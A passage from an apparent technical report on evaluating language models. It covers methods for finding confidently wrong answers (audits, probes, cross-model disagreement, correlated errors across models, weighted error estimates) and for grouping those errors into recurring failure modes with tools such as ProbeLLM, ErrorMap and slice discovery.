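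Some repeated answers depend on the order in which a question lists its options. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level four-option questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples in 77% of the runs, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Ding then shuffled the options of 48 questions. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across the orders on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Shuffling the options before resampling is therefore an easy way to expose some errors that plain resampling would miss.

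### A random audit as the baseline

The simplest way to find these errors is to draw confident answers at random and check each against evidence that does not come from the model. This finds errors slowly, but the share of wrong answers in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share among all the confident answers.

Suppose the invented team audits 150 of its 1,500 confident answers. It can expect about 12 that the grader marked wrong, and its estimate of the error rate has a margin of about four percentage points either way. Reviewers can check the other 138 or so for false passes. Even if they find none, about 30 could remain among the 1,380 answers the grader passed, because a standard approximation puts the 95% upper limit on the false-pass rate at 3/n, or 2.2% for 138 answers.

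A more elaborate search should find errors faster than this audit does. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, argue that it should also beat the rate that the model's own confidence predicts, since a tenth of the answers given at 90% ought to be wrong. They divide the number of errors found by the number expected:

$$\mathrm{SDR}=\frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_{q\in Q}(1-\hat p_q)}$$

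The standardized discovery ratio divides the number of answers marked wrong in Q, the set of checked answers, by the number expected from p̂, the model's confidence in each. In the invented evaluation, checking all 1,500 confident answers finds 120 marked wrong where confidence predicts 60, a ratio of 2. A random audit would also average 2, because the model is overconfident throughout that band. A search method would have to exceed 2 to show that it locates errors better than a random audit.

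### Searching where errors cluster

Lakkaraju and colleagues' search relies on confident errors clustering together. It starts with the inputs that a classifier has assigned to one chosen class with confidence above 0.65. An algorithm splits these inputs into groups with similar features and confidence, and attaches a short description to each group. The search then makes a fixed number of requests to the oracle for true labels.

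Choosing the next group to sample is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play. The search first checks one case from every group. After that it picks the group with the highest value of

$$\bar u_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where n is the number of checks so far, n_i is the number in group i, and ū_i is the average payoff there. An error found pays 1, less a charge for the cost of the check. The first term favours groups that have already yielded errors (exploitation), and the second favours groups with few checks (exploration). The full method also gives less weight to older checks, because each one removes a case and changes the share of errors left in the group.

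Suppose that, after 40 checks in total, one group has yielded four errors in 20 checks and another has yielded none in four. Ignoring costs, the first group scores 0.20 + 0.61 = 0.81 and the second scores 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the search checks the second group next. Returning to groups with few checks makes the search less likely to miss a cluster of errors because of a few unlucky draws, but it uses up a small budget quickly.

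In one test, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black. The search could check 20% of the confident cases. It kept returning to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and checked fewer white cats. It earned a higher total reward than random sampling, checking the least confident cases, or checking the cases least like the training data. However, the test suited the method, because the researchers had created the groups by leaving whole kinds of picture out of the training set.

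Bennette and colleagues later tested the bandit on three image datasets. In each of 1,000 runs, it checked 50 of 2,000 confident predictions. It found errors at about the same rate as random sampling. Its discovery ratio was close to 1 on two datasets and nearly 2 on the third, where random sampling also reached nearly 2. The bandit checked only 2.5% of the cases, compared with 20% in the original test, so it may have run out of checks before it could learn much.

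Bennette and colleagues did better with their own method, which looks for images whose label flips after an unusually small change to the pixels. On images of cats and dogs, it found about four times as many errors as the model's confidence predicted after 20 checks, and more than twice as many after 50. Text has no pixels to adjust, so the method doesn't apply directly to language models. The bandit could work for them, but only if someone first finds groups in which the model's errors cluster.

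### Ranking answers with a probe

A team can rank every answer by how suspicious it looks and review as many as it can from the top, instead of searching group by group. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this on FinQA, a set of questions that financial analysts wrote about company filings. Each question requires a model to find figures in a table or text and calculate something from them, such as a percentage change.

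Three open models each answered about 6,100 questions. Wang called an answer confident if eight further samples all gave the same number, to within 2%. The probe was a logistic regression on the model's hidden states two thirds of the way through its layers, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Wang compared the probe with token probabilities and with the probability the model assigned to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct.

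| Result on FinQA | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong, share of all answers | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| AUROC among confident answers: best output signal | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| AUROC among confident answers: probe | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |
| Confident errors caught by reviewing 20% of all answers: model's verdict | 23% | 7% | 22% |
| Confident errors caught by reviewing 20% of all answers: probe | 40% | 26% | 33% |

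Reviewing 20% of the answers at random would catch 20% of the confident errors. Ranking by Llama's own verdict caught 36% of all errors but only 7% of the confident ones, because it selected mostly visibly doubtful answers for review. A team that judges a review policy only by total errors caught can therefore miss that the policy does worse than random review on confident errors.

The probe still left 60% or more of the confident errors unreviewed at this budget. But among Qwen's confident answers, the 5% that the probe rated most suspicious were wrong 79% of the time, compared with 23% for confident answers overall. The probe's advantage was largest when the model had read the right figures but applied the wrong operation, or had got the sign wrong. A probe that used the hidden state from before the model began its answer caught almost as many confident errors, and slightly more for Llama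 and Gemma.

These probes learned from thousands of graded answers to the same kind of question. A probe trained on FinQA lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC on a second financial benchmark and usually did worse than the output signals. In a pilot, a probe on a network with random weights reached an AUROC of 0.625, so part of the score comes from surface features of the text. A team would need new labels for every new task and access to the model's internals.

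### Asking a second model

A second model can check an answer without any labels. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the question and the first model's answer, and measure how improbable it finds the words of that answer:

$$\mathrm{CMP}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_v(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

Here x is the question, y_t is token t of the answer, T is the number of tokens, and p_v is the probability that the second model gives each token. The result is called cross-model perplexity. In the paper's example, Llama 3 8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability. For a single-token answer, a probability of 0.02 would give a perplexity of 50, and a probability of 0.9 would give about 1.1. The second model only has to process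 the answer, which takes much less computation than generating its own.

Gorbett and Jana tested the signal on pairs of open models with up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, its average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token-level uncertainty. On school mathematics, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58. On trivia questions without supporting text, the first model's uncertainty did slightly better (0.78 against 0.75). These averages cover all answers, so they don't measure how well the signal finds confident errors.

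Having the second model produce its own answer and comparing the two answers takes more computation, but it can work much better. On mathematics, this raised the AUROC to 0.90 in pairs where the second model was clearly more accurate. On MMLU, the two approaches were nearly equal, at 0.76 and 0.75. Cross-model perplexity can also penalize a correct answer just because the second model would have worded it differently.

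Disagreement between models seems most useful where repeated sampling fails. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks that call for longer answers. When a model's samples agreed with each other, the models disagreed with one another more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Combining this disagreement with the variation within one model's samples ranked answers better than using the variation alone.

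### When models make the same mistake

A second model is no help when it makes the same mistake as the first. When Gorbett and Jana used Qwen2.5-7B to check Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the researchers suggest that they shared many of the same gaps in knowledge.

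Models from different companies also share confident errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got the same 15 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. They would have matched on about 31% of the 15 by chance, given how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 also matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten of 14 shared errors and Claude Opus 4.7 on six of 12, though the Opus result could be chance. On average, GPT-4.1 and the Claude models gave these shared wrong answers consistently across their samples. All four models got six of the questions wrong, but some of those six may have faulty answer keys (discussed in a later section).

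Ding's comparison is small, but larger ones had similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

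These figures are compatible with a result from Tan and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B. Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Kim and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, which leave few wrong answers to choose from. A second model can therefore expose many of the first model's errors by answering those questions correctly, yet still give the same wrong answer on most of the questions that both get wrong.

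Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much the overlap matters when two models judge whether claims are true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

$$\mathrm{FA}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.25, about the average the researchers measured for the models' text outputs, both would accept 2.1%. The first model would then fail to flag 2.1 percentage points of the 5% that the second model accepts.

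Choosing models from different families helps only a little. Across 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when they read the models' judgments with one kind of probe, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate did not fall at all. Lowering the correlation has a limited effect because the first term in the formula depends only on how often each model is wrong.

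They also found a way to prove, without knowing the truth, that two models share some errors. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but this check could prove only 2% to 11%. It misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

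Adding more models quickly reaches a limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of k correlated ones is worth:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation φ̄ between the nine models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In the Colombian test, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

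At least one of those 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not pick out the right answer. When every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can succeed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often this happened with 67 frontier models. It almost never happened on multiple-choice questions, but it did on open-ended mathematics and code. In those areas, estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models understated how often it happened by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

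Shared errors also produce false passes. A model used as a grader marks a wrong answer right if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that model graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. A team that grades with a model should therefore use human reviewers or outside sources to check its random audit.

### What to record for each error

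Each of these methods produces cases for review, and a reviewer can judge a case only if the evaluators recorded enough detail. In Ding's audit, the participants had not recorded the exact model versions or the times of their runs, and nobody could recover them later. Ding could not rule out that the model had changed between runs, and had to repeat part of the comparison on 48 questions with a known version. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. The repeat was too small to confirm that GPT-4.1's agreement was also a poorer guide to correctness.

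A useful record includes everything needed to rerun the case, everything that produced the mark, and why the case was reviewed. Here is one for an error from the invented evaluation.

| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Exact input | "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" |
| System prompt | "Answer in one line. Then state your confidence from 0 to 100." |
| Model version and time | Example model, version of 3 November 2026; run on 20 November 2026 at 14:05 UTC |
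| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 for the graded answer and 1.0 for ten further samples; limit of 200 tokens |
| Graded answer | Nur-Sultan |
| All samples | Nur-Sultan in ten of ten, with full texts attached |
| Raw confidence signal | Stated confidence of 97, not recalibrated; threshold 90 |
| Tool calls | One search for "Kazakhstan capital" |
| Retrieved text | Encyclopedia entry, copy dated May 2021, attached |
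| Reference answer | Astana; answer key version 1.2 |
| Grader | Exact match after normalisation, version 2.1; output "wrong" |
| Probability of selection for review | 1.0 (the team reviews every confident answer marked wrong) |
| Adjudicated cause | Pending |

Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, when its name changed back to Astana. The retrieved text shows that the model was given an outdated page. If the record left out this text, the error would look like a gap in what the model learned in training, and the team might try to fix the wrong part of the system. Running the question again might not reveal the cause, because the search could return a newer page.

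The record should include the raw confidence signal so that, if the team later recalibrates its scores, it can still tell which answers originally crossed the threshold. It should also include the version numbers of the answer key and the grader. If someone corrects the key in version 1.3, the team can then find every mark that depended on the old entry. The cause field stays empty until adjudication so that the first person to log the error doesn't record a guess.

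Saving complete prompts creates a privacy problem when they come from real users, who may include names, medical details or confidential documents. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. A team can store the text separately, with restricted access and a deletion date, and keep the scores, versions and selection probabilities for longer. Ding released anonymous participant numbers and counts of each answer, but not the questions, so readers can recompute the statistics but can't decide whether a particular question had a faulty answer key.

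### Estimating the error rate from selected cases

The selection probability is easy to overlook because it has no bearing on any single case. It becomes essential when someone wants to know how common errors are, since a search that works well fills the review pile with errors. If reviewers checked answer i with probability π_i, each checked answer stands for 1/π_i answers in the full set. The estimated number of errors among all N answers, and the estimated error rate, are

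$$\hat E=\sum_{i\in\text{checked}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i},\qquad \hat r=\frac{\hat E}{N}$$

where y_i is 1 if the review found answer i wrong and 0 if it did not. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

Wang needed weights of this kind in the financial study because, to save computation, the study drew the eight extra samples for every wrong answer from Qwen3-8B but for only 1,500 of its roughly 4,270 right answers. Of the 2,503 confident answers, 1,137 were wrong, an unweighted error rate of 45%. Each right answer in that group represents about 2.8 right answers in the full set, so the weighted rate is 23%.

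Suppose the invented model goes into use and gives 10,000 confident answers in a month, with no answer key. Cross-model perplexity flags 1,000 of them as suspicious. Reviewers check a random 200 of the flagged answers and a random 90 of the rest.

| Invented example | Answers | Checked | Selection probability | Found wrong | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 60 | 60 / 0.20 = 300 |
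| Not flagged | 9,000 | 90 | 0.01 | 3 | 3 / 0.01 = 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 290 | | 63 | 600 |

Of the checked answers, 22% were wrong, but the estimated error rate for all 10,000 answers is 6%. Half of the estimated errors are among the answers the second model did not flag, so reviewing only flagged answers would have missed them.

The estimate of 600 is imprecise because half of it depends on three cases. Its standard error is about 170, nearly all of it from the unflagged group. Checking 450 unflagged answers instead of 90 would reduce the standard error to about 80, if the error rate there stayed the same. A team that mainly wants to find errors should check flagged answers, but estimating the error rate requires checking more of the unflagged ones.

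The estimator works only if every answer had some chance of selection. If reviewers check only the 300 most suspicious answers, the others have zero probability of selection, and no weighting can account for the errors among them. Bandit searches also make weighting harder because they choose each group based on earlier findings, so the selection probabilities change with every check. The simplest solution is to run a small random audit alongside any targeted search and estimate the error rate from the audit alone.

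## Grouping errors into recurring failure modes

Correcting the 120 confident errors in the hypothetical evaluation one at a time would do little to prevent errors on other questions. If 30 of them have the same cause, a single repair could fix all 30 and prevent similar errors on new questions. To find such groups, a team has to sort the errors by how the model went wrong, but the easiest automatic methods sort them by subject.

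### Why errors cluster by topic

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Grouping questions with similar embeddings takes only a few lines of code, but it can group errors by subject rather than by mechanism. Suppose a model failed to convert milligrams to grams in a question about a medicine, and centimetres to metres in a question about a fence. The mechanism is the same, but the embeddings would put the first question with other medical questions and the second with questions about building. The medical group might also contain an error about an outdated vaccination rule, which shares only its subject with the failed conversion.

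Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *PROBELLM* that grouping errors by embeddings of the prompt alone mixes up different failure mechanisms within the same task. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of online comments about Bangladesh's July uprising, illustrates the difference between topic and mechanism. It sorted 2,789 comments whose sentiment a model had misjudged into 33 topics. Counting the errors by type came closer to identifying a mechanism, since 895 of them (32%) were neutral comments the model had labelled negative.

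One remedy is to add information about the model's performance to the embedding, but the information about the text can easily outweigh it. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. It describes each word with 768 numbers for its context and only two for performance, the probabilities that the two models gave the word. To keep the context from outweighing these probabilities, it scales them up until they make up 70% of the total magnitude.

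*FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks by which models fail on them and reports that this is more informative about failure modes than the text of the tasks. About 87% of its clusters contained tasks from at least two benchmarks. However, the same models may fail on two tasks because the tasks are equally hard or both have faulty answer keys, so someone still has to read the cases.

Clustering written descriptions of failures doesn't guarantee that they will be grouped by mechanism. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) embedded descriptions of how teams of AI agents had failed and sorted them into 16 clusters. The researchers chose 16 because it was the smallest number at which each cluster came mostly from one family of tasks, and splitting further revealed no new mechanisms. They then read the clusters and regrouped them by the stage at which the conversation went wrong, for example when an agent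 didn't ask its partner for missing information.

### Reading and labelling by hand

A team with 120 errors can read them all. For each error, a reviewer writes a short note on the first step that went wrong, without choosing from a fixed list. After about 20 notes, the reviewers group similar notes, then name and define each group. They keep reading and add a category whenever an error fits none of the existing ones, until new categories stop appearing. They then relabel the early errors, because some categories did not exist when the reviewers first read those errors.

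With a longer list, the team has to decide when to stop reading. A category that makes up a share p of the errors is absent from n randomly chosen ones with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 40 errors in a row reveal no new category, you are very unlikely to have missed one that accounts for 15% of errors, because it would have only a 0.2% chance of not appearing. You could still have missed one that accounts for 5%, which would have a 13% chance of not appearing. The standard Good–Turing method estimates the share of errors in unseen categories by dividing the number of categories seen exactly once by the number of errors read. If 60 errors include three categories with one case each, about 5% of all errors probably belong to unseen categories.

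Suppose the reviewers of the invented evaluation end up with these groups.

| Group (invented example) | Errors | Share | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in different units | 30 | 25% | Adds 2.5 metres and 90 centimetres to get 92.5 |
| Rules that have changed | 24 | 20% | Gives 18 as the minimum age for buying tobacco in the United States, which has been 21 since 2019 |
| Questions with an exception or negation | 18 | 15% | Names a magnetic metal when asked which one is not magnetic |
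| Ungrouped | 48 | 40% | No pattern shared with enough other errors |

How specific the error categories are matters as much as how many errors fall into each. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cites a manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. The analysis attributed 39% of the errors to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation, 4% to misunderstanding the question and 10% to other causes. These figures describe the benchmark well, but "reasoning" is too broad a category for a developer to do much with. A narrower category, such as "numbers in different units", would at least help the developer decide which questions to write next.

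### Clustering descriptions of errors

Huang and colleagues' tool, ProbeLLM, automates the notes by having GPT-5.2 compare the model's answer with the reference answer for each failure and describe the error. A second model then embeds the question and description together, so two failed conversions can be near each other even if one is about medicine and the other about fences.

ProbeLLM groups the embeddings with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for crowded regions. The algorithm first finds each point's core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. This is small in a crowded region and large in an empty one. It then replaces the ordinary distance d(a, b) between two points with

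$$d_{\mathrm{reach}}(a,b)=\max\{\mathrm{core}_k(a),\ \mathrm{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

Two points therefore count as close only if they are near each other and both lie in crowded regions. The algorithm starts with all points connected and gradually lowers the maximum distance for a connection, so the set splits into smaller pieces. It ignores pieces below a minimum size and keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of distances.

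Points outside these clusters form a noise class. K-means, a common alternative, has no such class. It needs the number of clusters in advance and assigns every point to one of them, so a one-off error ends up in the nearest group. With ProbeLLM, between 32% and 50% of failures were noise, depending on the model tested. The noise label means only that an error had too few close neighbours, so it may be a one-off or the first case of a pattern that the test set barely covers.

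A language model then describes each cluster. ProbeLLM gives it about three central failures, from the middle of the cluster, which show the typical error. It also provides several boundary failures, from the edge of the cluster, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. With only the central failures, the description could be too broad. The units group, for example, might be described as "fails at arithmetic" even though the tested model adds correctly whenever the units match. If that model gets 2.5 metres plus 0.9 metres right and 2.5 metres plus 90 centimetres wrong, the pair suggests that the problem is the conversion.

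Some of the resulting descriptions identify a mechanism. One cluster contains database designs that store an author's name in the table of books despite having a separate table for authors, so the two tables can become inconsistent. In another, a small error in one step of a long calculation on 32-bit numbers carries through to the final result. But Huang and colleagues also highlight a GPT-5.2 cluster centred on "Hyperfine Splitting in EPR Spectroscopy", which is a topic rather than a mechanism. Adding error descriptions reduces the influence of subject matter on the clusters but doesn't remove it.

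Five annotators checked the clusters with an intruder test. Each saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The failures in a cluster clearly have something in common, but it may be their subject rather than the type of error. A stricter test would use five failures on the same subject, such as a medical question with an outdated rule among four medical questions with failed conversions.

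### Searching for more failures

A benchmark may contain too few examples of a failure to form a cluster, so ProbeLLM also writes new questions. It arranges them in a tree, with each new question based on an earlier one, and searches the tree in two ways. To find new areas, the macro search picks a representative question from each group covered so far and asks a language model for a question on a different topic. The micro search stays near an earlier question and varies it, for example by changing a name or a property. The language model can search the web and run Python code to check the reference answers.

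ProbeLLM decides where to expand the tree by scoring each branch with nearly the same formula as the bandit search described earlier. The reward is the share of the branch's questions that the model got wrong. ProbeLLM uses the same rule to choose between the macro and micro searches. Unlike the bandit search, it creates its cases instead of drawing them from a fixed set.

In a test with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly answered 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions, compared with 38% to 67% of those from AutoDetect, an earlier tool. The failures ProbeLLM found also formed more clusters than the failures on the existing benchmarks, with 19 compared to 4 for Llama and 10 compared to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

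These figures don't measure how often a model fails in use, because the search concentrates on questions the model is expected to get wrong. A cluster may be large only because the search kept producing variations of one question. Huang and colleagues also found that models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86) and took this as a sign of more varied weaknesses. But every model answered the same number of questions, so weaker models had more failures to cluster, which could by itself produce much of the correlation.

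### Building a taxonomy with a language model

ErrorMap, the method of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, uses a language model instead of the clustering algorithm. The analyst model, gpt-oss-120b in their experiments, receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant passage. It then identifies the first major error and gives it a short label. The method focuses on the first error because later mistakes often follow from it.

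In the second stage, the model reads the labels in batches and proposes categories with descriptions. It revises the categories as it reads more batches, reviews the final list, and then assigns each label to one category. It can repeat the process within a category to create subcategories, up to three levels deep.

Two of their examples, both incomplete answers, show how grouping by failure mode brings together errors from unrelated subjects. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was asked to find every positive integer solution of a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. It found 10, 10 and 1 and mentioned all three orders, but gave only one as its final answer. GPT-4o, asked what the drug Tasmar contains, named the active ingredient and explained what the drug treats, but left out the inactive ingredients.

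Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied the method to 83 models and 35 datasets. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, 7,049 in total. This produced 17 categories, which they published as ErrorAtlas. The table lists the eight most common categories and their shares on three difficult reasoning benchmarks.

| Category | All 35 datasets | MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
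| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Misinterpretation of the task | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | Under 1% |
| Irrelevant content | 7.1% | Under 1% |
| Factual error | 5.7% | 3% |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected missing elements, given how common they are. The ranking depends heavily on the choice of datasets, though, and the collection includes many tests of function calling and formatting, where omissions count as failures. The first column also appears to average over datasets, since the 947 logical errors on the three reasoning benchmarks alone would make up 13% of all 7,049 failures. Many of the models date from 2024, so the shares may not hold for current models.

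ErrorAtlas scored highly on two checks. One was coverage, with 95.2% of failures fitting one of its 17 categories. But broad categories make high coverage easy to achieve, and a taxonomy with the single category "wrong answer" would cover 100% of failures.

In the other check, a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared a failure's assigned label with another label picked at random and chose the better one. It chose the assigned label 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But the random alternative is often obviously wrong, such as "inappropriate refusal" for an arithmetic mistake. Random selection seldom pairs similar categories such as "logical reasoning error" and "incomplete reasoning", which are harder to tell apart. The 92% figure also measures agreement between two models, which may misread failures in the same way.

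On MMLU-Pro, ErrorMap divided GPT-4o's errors in roughly the same proportions as the manual analysis. This is some evidence that ErrorMap's labels are accurate, but it doesn't show that individual errors were labelled correctly. Two people could each attribute 39% of the errors to reasoning without picking any of the same ones.

The strongest evidence that a language model can recover experts' categories comes from robotics. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses recordings of robots failing at kitchen tasks, which experts had sorted into eight failure modes. One model explained each failure, and another grouped the explanations. The paper compares these groups with those of BERTopic, a standard tool that clusters embeddings and describes each cluster by its typical words, which for one cluster were "the, water, to, mug, pot".

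BERTopic scored 0.70 for agreement with the experts' categories, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.88 when a language model described its clusters. A single run of the new method averaged 0.85, no better than BERTopic with those descriptions. Merging several runs with differently worded prompts raised the score to 0.96. A language model also judged these matches. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that no single taxonomy is correct, since different methods can reveal different aspects of the same failures.

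### Slice discovery

ErrorMap and ProbeLLM's clustering step start from a model's failures, whereas slice discovery, an older line of research, searches the whole dataset for subsets on which a model does unusually badly. Most of this work concerns images. In one well-known case, a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays relied on the presence of chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. It often missed collapsed lungs in patients who had no drain and still needed treatment.

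Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, define an underperforming slice formally. Let S be 1 for inputs in the slice and 0 for all others, and let ℓ measure how well the model's output h(X) for input X matches the true label Y, for example 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The model underperforms on the slice if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=1]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=0]-\varepsilon$$

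A slice qualifies if average performance inside it is lower than outside it by more than a margin ε, which the user chooses. With a margin of 10 percentage points, a slice with 80% accuracy qualifies if accuracy elsewhere is above 90%. Applying this definition requires data on the successes inside the slice as well as the failures, but an error log contains only the failures.

Domino, a method developed by Eyuboglu and colleagues, embeds images and text in the same space. It then looks for groups of images with similar embeddings, true labels and model predictions, and describes each group with the phrase whose embedding is closest. The researchers tested it in 1,235 settings where they already knew of a group of images on which the model performed poorly. Domino found that group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

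People also have to draw the right conclusion from a slice. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to study groups of 20 images and describe where an object-detection model did badly. The groups came from the algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot or from a random sample of the model's errors. The researchers then collected images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that type of object.

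The students wrote 180 descriptions, and the researchers found enough matching images to test 136. The share of tested descriptions that were correct was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

Groups that looked coherent did not yield more accurate descriptions. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select failures within a group and leave out its successes. If a model misses broccoli on pizza in a few photographs but finds it in hundreds of others, an algorithm may show only the misses, and the viewer concludes that pizza is the problem. Three students looked at each group, and all three described the same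 problem for only 25% of the groups. The study covered one image model, so the percentages may not carry over to text, but a log of 120 errors also leaves out the successes.

Active slice discovery involves a person earlier. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single error. When asked whether London or Montreal is further north, GPT-5 answered Montreal, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. An algorithm could then suggest a similar case, such as whether moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris means going north or south, which GPT-5 also got wrong. An annotator decides whether the case belongs to the same pattern, a classifier learns from the answer, and the process repeats, usually with the cases the classifier is least certain about.

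Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on online comments that people had already labelled, using the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. For one slice, comments that had drawn disagreement, a classifier reached 86% accuracy with 250 labels out of 12,504. Slices with a shared vocabulary, such as comments mentioning Christians, took a few hundred labels. Slices defined by readers' reactions were harder, and in some setups accuracy barely improved with 1,000 labels. Failure modes such as the unit errors may be closer to these harder slices, because their questions needn't share any words. People had defined the slices beforehand, so the experiment measured how many labels a classifier needs to identify the members of a known slice. It didn't test whether the procedure can discover a new one.

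### Testing a grouping

A team can test whether its groups are stable by repeating the clustering on random subsets of the errors. In the invented evaluation, it could draw 100 subsets of 96 errors each, cluster every subset, and record how often each pair of errors lands in the same cluster when the subset includes both. If the 30 unit errors stay together in nearly every run, the group doesn't depend on a few particular cases.

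Huang and colleagues measured something similar by varying HDBSCAN's settings for minimum cluster size and density. For pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting, they calculated the share of all settings that kept the pair together. The averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model tested. Huang and colleagues call these averages high, but at 0.55 the average pair was separated or marked as noise under almost half the settings. The choice of settings is a general weakness of these methods. *CB-SLICE* (2026) points out that researchers often choose the number of slices by rule of thumb, even though this number strongly affects the quality of the slices.

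Ashury-Tahan and colleagues rebuilt the ErrorAtlas taxonomy on new samples. With a larger sample and a reworded prompt, the new taxonomy recovered 88% of the original categories. With a smaller model and a sample half the size of the original, it recovered 52%, including eight of the ten most common. Because each rerun changed several things at once, it isn't clear how much of the loss came from the sample.

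Agreement between two labellers shows whether the definitions are clear enough for others to use. Both people label the same errors separately, and the team corrects their agreement for chance with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

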